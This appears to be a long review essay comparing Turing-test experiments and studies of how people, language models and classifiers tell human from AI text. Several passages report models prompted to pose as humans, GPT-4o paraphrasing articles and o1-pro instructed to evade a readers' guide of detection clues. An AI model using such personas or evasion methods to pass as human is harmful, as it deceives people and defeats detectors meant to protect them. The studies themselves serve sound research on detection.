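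Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers have reported passes. In their own study, the median computer game lasted about 12 minutes, and only four of the 74 games of both types ended within five minutes, all with correct verdicts. A 14-minute limit would have cut short about four in ten of the computer games.

But interrogators who used extra time didn't necessarily need it. With no time limit, someone who was nearly sure after three minutes might have kept chatting for another ten. Temtsin and colleagues tested whether duration predicted accuracy and found no significant effect. That isn't evidence that time was unimportant in the computer game, because only one of the 22 mistakes in the analysis was made there, and the rest came from the man-imitates-woman game.

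That second game is better evidence of how much patience can help. Its interrogators worked under the same supervision, also without a time limit, and took a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as those looking for a computer, yet they did no better than chance. The tasks differ, and a man who knows the local culture is hard to detect as an impostor, but the game shows that attentive people with unlimited time can still perform at chance when they have no reliable way to tell the contestants apart.

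GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, may simply have been easy to catch. Its odd prompt in New Zealand required it to pose as a student at the university and "answer in formal language" in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors and seldom asking questions back. The persona that worked so well in San Diego, by contrast, used slang and a casual manner. GPT-4o also fooled most readers of its transcripts when it wrote informally.

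Models of that generation also did badly in some short games. In San Diego, interrogators caught GPT-4o with the basic prompt in 79% of five-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a test by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. If such a model is caught in about eight games in ten after five minutes, unlimited time and close supervision can add at most two more. The prompts and players differed between these tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the time limit matters less than the 97% figure might imply.

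Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because, they argue, progress has become incremental. They also note that in the fifteen-minute replication in San Diego, the models passed by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had, and they ask whether still longer games would reverse the outcome. A test in Finland of a newer model gives some reason to doubt their view.

### Thirty minutes or more, in Finnish

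In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) registered a prediction before the experiment that Finnish judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. They expected this because language models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

Thirty-six people completed the test from their own computers in May 2026. Each judged one game while acting as the human witness in another. The judge typed a question, and the software sent it to another participant and to ChatGPT, then displayed both answers together so that the judge couldn't use reply speed to identify the human. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges had to ask at least three questions before their final verdict and could take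 as long as they wanted.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write a suitable persona prompt. The resulting instructions were to pose as a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question, and to avoid lists and overly balanced arguments. The researchers added one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's. They acknowledge that this may have helped the model, because judges could no longer spot it by the length of its replies.

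Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers counted any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided. ChatGPT passed by the standard they had set in advance.

A sample of 36 is too small to establish that the model was indistinguishable from a person. The 95% confidence interval around 17 correct verdicts runs from about 32% to 63%, so the judges may have been somewhat better than chance. They would have needed 25 correct verdicts to do significantly better than chance on a standard test, and a group whose true accuracy was 65% would get that many only about a third of the time. The whole interval is far below the 97% in New Zealand, so bad luck can't explain that difference.

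The long games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, barely more than San Diego interrogators asked in five minutes. The Finnish participants also had to answer somebody else's questions, wait for replies and explain each choice. They had no financial reason to get the answer right, as the only reward was a raffle for four €50 gift cards. However, only 36 of the 66 people who signed up finished, so those who stayed were probably among the more patient.

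Segersven and Henttonen also took the 178 verdicts that judges gave after individual questions and sorted them by the reason for each verdict. The score in the table is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. A score of 1 means every verdict was right, and 0 is the score expected from guessing at random.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
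|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed abilities and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did clearly worse than chance, and half of all judges started with that approach. Those who looked for known limits of AI did best, although with only 24 verdicts their advantage fell just short of statistical significance. The categories are also rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed on how to categorize 39% of the verdicts and settled these by discussion.

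The most misleading cue was colloquial Finnish. Judges cited it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the two respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said, in loose spoken Finnish, not to stress so much about what others think. The other recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, ignoring what either had said. Segersven and Henttonen present this as typical of the mistake.

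This is directional error, as the judges noticed a real difference but drew the opposite conclusion from the correct one. Treating colloquial language as a sign of the machine would have given the right answer in 15 of the 17 cases where a judge reached a decision. Without these 23 verdicts, the judges were right 64 times, wrong 55 times and undecided 36 times, which is slightly better than chance. This figure is only a rough guide to how they would have done without the cue, because removing the worst cue after the fact can easily improve a score.

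Their rule of thumb was reasonable. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a group, language was consistently the best way to catch them, because outsiders got the local way of speaking wrong. ChatGPT was prompted to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, and it did this well enough to seem more Finnish than some of the real Finns did.

### When more time helps

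Set side by side, the three experiments show no simple relationship between time and accuracy.

| Experiment | Model and persona | Time | Reasons to pay attention | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced version | Llama 3.2 1B, quirky human | 5 minutes | Quiz and $0.50 bonus | 71% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | No limit, median of 12 minutes | Supervision, one game each | 97% |
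| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, casual young Finn | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Gift-card raffle | 47%, with 8% undecided |

The claim that judges can identify the model if they have more time fits the New Zealand result, where people questioned an older model with a stiff persona until they were satisfied. It doesn't fit the Finnish result, where judges faced a newer model with a casual persona and had the weakest incentive to question it hard. Any of these differences could have produced the lower score, and the three experiments differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

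Extra time is likely to help a judge only if the judge's decisions about individual answers are right more often than wrong. Suppose a judge decides after each question which answer looks human and finally goes with the majority. If each decision has an independent 60% chance of being right, the final verdict will be right 68% of the time after five questions and 75% after eleven, about the number in San Diego's fifteen-minute games. If each has only a 40% chance, because the judge relies on a misleading cue, accuracy falls from 32% after five questions to 25% after eleven. In Finland, the decisions after individual questions were right 66 times and wrong 70 times, so more questions of the same kind would hardly have improved the judges' accuracy.

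Extra time can also help if the model becomes easier to recognize as the conversation goes on, as older models often did. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, asked 236 volunteers to read pairs of conversations and pick out the one with a machine. Volunteers failed to spot GPT-4 in 51.9% of cases after three turns, but in 38.9% after ten. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the rate fell from 51.8% to 32.1%.

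One likely reason is that the models became wordier. In conversations where the two sides took turns, Claude's messages after three turns were about two words longer than those of the person it was imitating, and after ten turns they were about twelve words longer. The volunteers, who only read transcripts, could notice this without asking clever questions. In Finland, the instruction to match the human's length removed that clue. Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 escaped detection only 13.3% of the time after 110 turns, but the model had written both sides of the first 100 turns itself, so that figure is weak evidence about a long conversation with a real person.

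More recent studies have found no clear benefit from longer conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group discussions from AI-generated ones and were right 61% of the time. Thread length had no significant effect, though accuracy was close to chance for threads of 16 posts, perhaps because long threads made it harder to stay focused. *Human or Machine?* also found no significant trend in accuracy as spoken dialogues got longer.

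### Two hours with each candidate

The strictest well-known terms for a Turing test come from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said a computer would pass by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said it would not. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. By comparison, the longest Finnish game lasted 100 minutes, including both respondents and the judge's own turn as a witness.

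To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates, the computer and three humans, from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. The ranking guards against generous judges, because a judge who calls all four candidates human must still rank one of them last.

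Three judges are too few for a precise estimate, however long the interviews are. Under Kurzweil's rules, a committee chooses the judges. Each side supplies one committee member, and those two choose a third to represent the middle ground. The committee would have to choose judges willing to concentrate for eight hours. If all three judges lost interest and flipped coins, at least two would call the computer human half the time.

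## Human and machine judges compared on the same text

If Kurzweil's judges each interviewed a computer for two hours and still took it for a person, its answers may have contained no clues (a failure of encoding), or the judges may have missed clues that were there (a failure of readout). In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao and colleagues distinguished these explanations by giving the same texts to people, language models and a simple statistical classifier. If the classifier can sort texts that people can't, the texts contain information that the people failed to use.

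### Find the AI, or find the human

The texts came from the Strange Stories test, which measures how well people reason about other minds. Each short story involves something such as a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. Zhao and colleagues collected answers from people and from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges could not identify a model's answers by their mistakes. They did not tell the models to imitate a person.

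Each of 3,824 people on Prolific then read one story with two answers, one human and one AI. Half had to identify the AI's answer and half the human's. These tasks are logically equivalent, since identifying one answer also identifies the other. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained answers from their own generation of model.

| Judge | AI answers by | Task | *d′* | Correct (approx.) |
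|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 75% |
| People | GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 0.79 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human | −1.11 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human | 2.01 | 84% |

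The percentages are converted from *d′*, which Zhao and colleagues define as *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. In this experiment, a hit means saying "first" when the target came first, and a false alarm means saying "first" when it came second. If a judge favours neither position and is right at a rate of *p*, the hit rate is *p* and the false-alarm rate is 1 − *p*. So *d′* = 2*z*(*p*), and *p* = Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ turns a position back into a rate. For a *d′* of 0.77, that gives Φ(0.385), or 65%. The figures for GPT-4 as judge also allow for its bias towards whichever answer came first.

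Many researchers divide by √2 when a judge sees both items at once. The estimate for Rahimov and colleagues' two-window games includes this division and the figure here does not, so 71% correct corresponds to about 0.8 there and 1.10 here.

The conversion probably understates GPT-5's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues calculated *d′* for each pair of answers from four verdicts in each order, using a correction that keeps perfect scores from becoming infinite. With this correction, even a judge that made no mistakes would score only 2.56, which converts to 90% accuracy. Allowing for this, GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time, and the figures for people would rise by a few points at most.

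### A difference that people missed

To test whether the human and AI answers differed, Zhao and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to predict which answer in a pair was human. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pairs with the human first and pairs with the AI first, was 98.3% for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People scored 55% to 65% on the GPT-5 pairs, even though the researchers had picked the twelve features from the reasons judges gave for their choices.

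People had trouble with GPT-5 largely because of readout, or how well they used the cues in the text. The cues themselves (encoding) also weakened, since GPT-5's answers were measurably closer to human ones than the older model's. But the classifier's performance fell by about six percentage points between the two models, while people's fell by 10 or 16, depending on the task.

On the same 120 pairs of answers, people were right about 65% of the time when they looked for GPT-5's answer and 55% when they looked for the human's, so the texts can't explain the difference. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how humans do. The San Diego interrogators had to pick the human, which was the harder task with these pairs, though the wording of the task may matter less in a live conversation.

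Other classifiers have also separated human from AI text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% from stylistic features alone for most of the models tested, but only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B.

### The cues people used

When human judges tried to tell GPT-4's answers from human ones, they relied mainly on length. They tended to pick the longer answer as the AI's, which it usually was. GPT-5's answers were no longer than the human ones, and the best remaining clues were their denser punctuation and fewer typos. Judges made little use of either clue and still gave length substantial weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges were applying a rule learned from older chatbots.

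The researchers scored how closely each group's use of cues matched the classifier's, on a scale from −1, where the group reads every cue backwards, to 1. Against GPT-4, people scored 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. Against GPT-5, they scored 0.62 and 0.35, respectively. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks.

GPT-4 was a poor judge because it tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. The longer answer was the AI's, so GPT-4 did much worse than chance when asked to find the human.

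People who used chatbots at least a few times a week did better than the rest in one of the four conditions, picking out the AI's answer in the GPT-5 pairs. In that condition, they gave length less weight and made better use of punctuation and typos. This fits the idea that people's rules for spotting AI text go out of date unless they keep using new models. The evidence is thin, because frequent users had no clear advantage when picking out the human's answer in the same pairs, and people who choose to use chatbots often may differ in other ways.

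Judges also had to explain their choices, and their explanations were only partly accurate. GPT-5 wrote that detailed, readable, analytical answers seemed like AI, although its choices treated those qualities as signs of a human. People were better at describing whether they had treated a cue as a sign of AI or of a human. But those looking for the AI among the GPT-5 pairs did no better than chance at naming the cues that predicted their choices. An annotator can therefore give a reason that shows they read the text but not what decided their verdict.

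### Carelessness or lack of practice?

Zhao and colleagues didn't vary pay, time or instructions to take care, so their experiment can't show whether people missed the cues because they rushed or because they didn't know which ones mattered. Typos and punctuation are easy to skim past. We would expect weak use of cues both from careful readers who don't know what to look for and from a crowd in which many people clicked at random.

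If attentive people were as accurate as the classifier and guessing explained the whole gap, about 65% of verdicts would have to be guesses when people were asked to find GPT-5's answer, and nearly 90% when they were asked to find the human's. It's hard to see why the second instruction would make people guess so much more often, so some attentive people were probably relying on poor cues.

A Japanese experiment screened for effort more strictly. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, trained a classifier on 100 public comments by people and 350 by seven language models. It used patterns of grammar and function words, such as particles and conjunctions, and labelled 99.8% of the comments correctly. The researchers then showed a few of the same texts to 1,103 people online. They discarded everyone who failed an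 attention check or finished in under three minutes, but the remaining 403 were still poor at telling the human and AI texts apart. Each person saw only one human text and one from each model, so the result depends heavily on which texts the researchers picked. But it suggests that removing the most careless respondents doesn't bring people close to the classifier's accuracy.

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues worried that online workers might be bad judges, so they repeated their tests in the laboratory. Supervision made only a small difference, with similar results for image captions and word associations and slightly better results for conversations.

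Classifiers have an advantage unrelated to effort because researchers train them on labelled examples. Each person in Zhao and colleagues' experiment made one choice and got no feedback. Zhang and colleagues' fully trained classifier recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of AI captions, while people recognised 67% and 46%. The researchers then retrained their classifiers on only as many examples as people had received in a short practice round with feedback. With this limited training, the classifier did worse than people on captions, better on word associations, and about the same on conversations. The practice round did not significantly improve people's performance, but it was very short compared with the classifiers' original training.

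### Asking the questions or reading the transcript

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), live interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, while people who read the transcripts later were right 48.6% of the time. The interrogators may have done better because they could follow up a suspicious reply. However, the two groups came from different populations, so the readers may just have been worse judges.

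Rathi and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judging the Judges* with both groups drawn from the same population at the same time. Live interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, which is not a significant difference. Readers recognised human witnesses about as often as interrogators did (73% against 71%) and machines somewhat less often (53% against 60%). Interrogation may still improve accuracy by a few points, but most of the earlier gap seems to have come from who the judges were. One explanation Rathi and colleagues offer is that interrogators didn't know which questions would expose a machine.

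Zhang and colleagues found a far larger gap. Their transcript readers performed close to chance, while live judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. But the people in the transcripts were chatting about films and sport and had no reason to test whether their partner was human. The live judges chose their own questions and compared two respondents directly, and they may have recognized the model by its refusals to answer on safety grounds. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, live judges began to make mistakes. Asking questions is therefore most useful when the machine has a known weakness to ask about.

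### Machine judges that say "human"

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o. It was right only 49% of the time, and they concluded that it was a significantly worse judge than people. Most of the shortfall looks like response bias. GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, although nearly two-thirds were machines, and it correctly identified 92% of the humans and 25% of the machines. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.7, the same as for the human readers and only slightly below the live interrogators' 0.8. GPT-4o seems to have picked up about as much from the transcripts as the human readers did, but needed far more evidence to label a witness "AI".

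Newer models can be just as reluctant to label text as AI. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages and later asked them to pick out AI messages from a mixture that included students' own. The two models called at most 7% and 14% of their own messages AI, respectively. Their confidence ratings, at least Claude's, distinguished AI from human messages better than those labels suggest. With the best of five prompts, Claude rated a randomly chosen AI message as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one 90% of the time, and with the worst prompt 69% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the range was 53% to 73%. People reached 82% on messages from the same set.

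Some smaller models ranked the messages backwards. Laubrock examined six open-weight models and found that their internal states distinguished human from AI text well, but their answers were often at or below chance. The failure was therefore in turning those internal states into answers. Training the models as chat assistants made their answers worse on average.

### Turing test transcripts as a benchmark

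In Inverse Turing Bench, Hager and colleagues had models choose between two San Diego transcripts, so the models couldn't call everything human. The best machine judges beat the original interrogators on this test.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

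The persona prompt that misled the interrogators also worked on the two language models, whose scores dropped from near perfect to not far above chance. Extra reasoning hardly helped, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 77.6% with no reasoning and 77.9% with the maximum allowed. Some older or smaller models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than people, and GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time.

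GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, had the highest accuracy, at 89.4%. The persona made little difference to its accuracy. GPTZero detected ELIZA only 59% of the time, because a 1960s program doesn't write like a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. Without ELIZA, GPTZero's accuracy was about 93%. The format also helped GPTZero, which was right 77% of the time when it had to label witnesses one by one.

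These scores may overstate the mach ​ines' ability. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' output in training. A detector judging text from a newly released model would not have that advantage.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

People picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73% of games, but a detector could still tell most such conversations from human ones. Whether the model was "indistinguishable" from a human therefore depends on the judge, and a claim that it was can be checked only if it specifies which judge.

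A claim should also specify what tools the judge had. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) counts a model as a successful mimic when a trained classifier's accuracy falls to about 50%. That is usually harder than fooling people, but it depends on the classifier. When Hager and colleagues trained one on the witnesses' word frequencies, it scored 47%, which looks like a failure of encoding. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the full conversations, scored 78%. A classifier's success proves that a difference exists, but it may fail only because it used the wrong features.

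Conditions matter because cues don't always carry over from one kind of text to another. Laubrock trained classifiers on the internal states of models reading newspaper articles, then applied them to the chat messages. The classifiers tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A person who had learned to spot AI in news could make the same mistake in a group chat. The ranking of judges also reversed in speech, with people ahead of the AI judges. People were right about the recorded dialogues in *Human or Machine?* 73% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of nine AI judges.

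The right judge and conditions depend on what the claim is for. Someone estimating how many people a chatbot could defraud needs to know how often it fools unaided strangers who are half paying attention, which a classifier's 92.5% score doesn't measure. A website trying to keep bots out can run a detector on every account, so it needs to know how often the chatbot gets past the detector.

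## Telling machine-written text apart: hurried crowd workers and practised readers

People who miss clues that a classifier can find may be reading too fast, or may never have learned what to look for. In 2021, two teams tested Mechanical Turk workers, whom language researchers then relied on for cheap judgments of text. In 2025, a third team assembled a panel of five readers whose combined vote misjudged one article in 300.

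### Short training on GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. The machine-written text came from either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words and explained each answer, for $1.25 in total. At the researchers' estimate of $10 an hour, that allows seven and a half minutes for the whole task. Across all their experiments, they discarded the work of 18.6% of participants because their explanations were vague, copied from the passage or contradicted their answers.

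The remaining workers were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 experiments and 49.9% in the GPT-3 experiments. Guessing would give 50% in both. Workers in the GPT-3 experiments labelled about 65% of the texts human, although only half were, and they were about as confident as those in the GPT-2 experiments. Nearly half of the reasons they gave concerned form, such as spelling or style, and only a quarter concerned content. One worker wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up." Others cited the same features, including spelling errors, as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

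Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers. Accuracy was 52% after written instructions warning that grammar and style could mislead. It was 55% after three practice passages, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, and 53% when each practice passage was shown next to its human-written or machine-written counterpart. Only the second method was significantly better than no training, and its improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken alone.

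The practice passages led workers to focus more on content, which was a more useful clue. Half of their reasons now concerned content, twice the earlier share, but they gave few extra correct answers. The researchers had also planned a more demanding exercise, in which workers rewrote machine text to make it sound human, but dropped it because fewer than 30% of workers finished.

### Thirteen seconds a story

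*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska et al., 2021) studied quality ratings instead of detection. Workers read stories of up to 150 words, some written by Reddit users and some by a GPT-2 model. They rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the writing prompt and likability, and earned 20 cents per story.

Mechanical Turk's records overstated how long many workers spent on each story, because they accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them. The researchers therefore measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker averaged six minutes a story according to the platform, but their median time between submissions was 13 seconds. Reading a typical story in 13 seconds requires a pace of about 600 words a minute, more than twice the normal rate, and leaves no time for the four ratings. The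 fastest of the English teachers who later did the same job took about four times as long.

Removing every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds discarded about 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. Hiring people with better records hardly helped. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 completed tasks, the filter removed 35% of ratings, probably because employers on the platform seldom reject bad work.

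The published before-and-after scores cover one batch of human-written stories. Removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33 and the average grammar score from 3.86 to 4.04. Relevance barely changed (3.71 to 3.74), and likability fell slightly (3.73 to 3.67). If the filter removed the usual 42% from this batch, the discarded ratings averaged between 3.3 and 3.8 on all four questions. Workers would produce roughly that pattern if they clicked a little above the middle of the scale regardless of the question.

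Karpinska and colleagues give no filtered scores for GPT-2's stories, so we can't tell whether the slower workers distinguished them from the human ones. They did compare other ways of collecting the ratings. The ranges in the table cover three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days.

| Raters | Story by | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
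| Workers, one story at a time | Person | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories together | Person | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Three English teachers | Person | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Three English teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

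GPT-2's sentences were grammatical, but its stories often strayed from the prompt within a few lines. The teachers marked the stories down heavily for this, while workers who saw one story at a time gave them almost the same relevance score as the human-written stories had received on the third day. Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together did notice the difference, probably because the human story gave them a standard for comparison. Better pay can't be the reason, since they earned 35 cents for the two stories, slightly less per story than before.

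Carelessness may account for most of the remaining gap between these workers and the teachers. Suppose 42% of the ratings were the same for both kinds of story, and everyone else was as discerning as a teacher. The teachers' gaps between human and GPT-2 stories would then shrink from 0.65 to 0.38 for coherence, from 1.28 to 0.74 for relevance and from 0.73 to 0.42 for likability. The workers' actual gaps were 0.44, 0.79 and 0.49. The match is rough and could be a coincidence, since the share of hurried workers varied so much between experiments, but this explanation doesn't assume the teachers had any special talent.

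The teachers also had more chance to settle on a standard. The same three teachers rated 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 by GPT-2. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their marks, while most crowd workers rated only one or two.

### Five readers and 300 articles

Karpinska later studied readers who were much harder to fool. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to read non-fiction articles, mostly 600 to 900 words long. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half, one for each human-written article, using the same title and subtitle. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title. They judged whether a person or a machine had written it, rated their confidence and explained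 their judgement in a paragraph. They earned $2 an article and got no feedback.

Each of the five batches of 60 articles used a different model or way of disguising the text. The last two used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

| AI articles by | Caught by majority vote | Worst and best single reader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 87% and 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 of 30 | 80% and 100% |
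| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 of 30 | 87% and 100% |
| o1-pro | 29 of 30 | 17% and 100% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known clues | 30 of 30 | 0% and 100% |

The panel's majority vote misjudged only one of 300 articles, and it never called a human article AI. Individual readers averaged about 91% accuracy. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong on about two of 300 articles, so voting explains most of the near-perfect score. It helped that the readers looked for different things. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another looked for quotations that sounded unnatural, and a third paid attention to how the article flowed. Voting would have done little for Clark and colleagues' workers, because a majority of five random guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

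Vocabulary came up in 53% of the panel's explanations, with "testament" and "crucial" among the typical giveaways. Sentence structure came up in 36%, often because the text kept listing things in threes. The readers also mentioned grammar and punctuation (25%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations in which every expert sounded the same (22%). Inexperienced readers knew that word choice mattered but suspected any fancy word. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, so they misjudged many articles by human journalists.

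Russell and colleagues tried to disguise the articles in the third batch by having GPT-4o reword them sentence by sentence. The panel still classified all 60 articles correctly. If anything, the rewording seems to have added clues, since 88% of the correct explanations for these articles mentioned vocabulary, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's ordinary articles. A person editing AI text by hand might disguise it better than a model paraphrasing its own output.

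For the last batch, the researchers paid the readers to list their clues, turned the lists into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade it. Four readers each caught at least 87% of these articles. The fifth took contractions and slang as signs of human writing and missed all 30. The Finnish judges made the same mistake with colloquial speech, but here the other four readers outvoted the fifth.

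### Time, practice or ability

The panel had more time and more practice with AI prose than the Mechanical Turk workers, and probably more ability because of how the researchers chose its members.

Time alone is not enough for readers to detect machine-written text. Russell and colleagues gave the first batch of articles to four other readers who rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They did the same task as the panel on the same terms, with a week to finish and a paragraph to write about each article. They caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. They were nearly as confident as the panel.

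It is unclear whether hurried workers would improve if they slowed down. Karpinska and colleagues' 40-second filter compares people who chose to hurry with people who didn't, and the second group may also have been better readers. The comparison with teachers doesn't settle the question either. Teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story, against a recorded 135 for workers, but long pauses by workers juggling several tasks inflate their average. A proper test would assign reading times at random, which none of the three teams did.

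The title of Russell and colleagues' paper attributes readers' accuracy to practice, but the way they recruited readers makes it hard to separate practice from ability. In a pilot with five readers, only one did well, and that person edited AI-written text every day. The researchers then found ten more people who often used language models and had worked in editing or writing, and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five of the ten got at least four articles right and went on to the rest of the first batch, where four of them scored 90% or more. Those four and the successful pilot reader became the panel.

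Six of the ten experienced users were not selected for the panel. The entrance test was deliberately hard, so some of them might have done well on ordinary articles, but the design shows only that some practised people are excellent. The panel's score on the first batch is also partly circular, because the researchers used that batch to choose its members. The other 240 articles are a fairer test. Individual accuracy on those was still about 90%, so the panel had not simply been lucky.

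Of the four weak readers, one used chatbots daily but not for writing, and another was a copywriter who had never used one. These two cases hint that practice matters. Perhaps neither writing skill nor time with AI is enough without regularly working on AI prose, though one person of each kind is very little evidence. Other evidence points to ability. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites an experiment by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, was strongly associated with detection. Experience with smartphones and social media was not, but that experience is very different from editing a chatbot's drafts.

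Knowing a subject doesn't seem to substitute for practice with AI text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists who judged abstracts from their own field were right 49.3% of the time. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), describes 63 university lecturers in Germany who recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. It also describes seven instructors who did little better than chance on questions written for their students.

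### Learning from feedback

To test whether practice itself helps, researchers need to give it to a random half of their participants. The largest recent experiment of this kind on text appears to be *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. In early 2025, 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of passages about 100 words long. Both passages continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Everyone judged 17 scored pairs and three attention checks. Half learned the right answer after each pair, and the rest saw their results only at the end.

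Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those without. The 95% confidence intervals (62.4% to 67.8% and 52.0% to 58.7%) don't overlap. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from each pair to the next. Without feedback, the odds didn't change significantly as participants read more passages.

Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening participants' tendency to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were about eight times as high when that assumption held as when it didn't. With feedback, they were about three times as high. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong most of the time, but several people in the group without feedback were, presumably because they stuck to a faulty rule.

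The researchers had already excluded 33 people who failed an attention check, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the 55.4%. Among those who remained, the time spent on a pair did not predict accuracy, but people may have spent longer on the hardest pairs, which would hide any benefit of slowing down.

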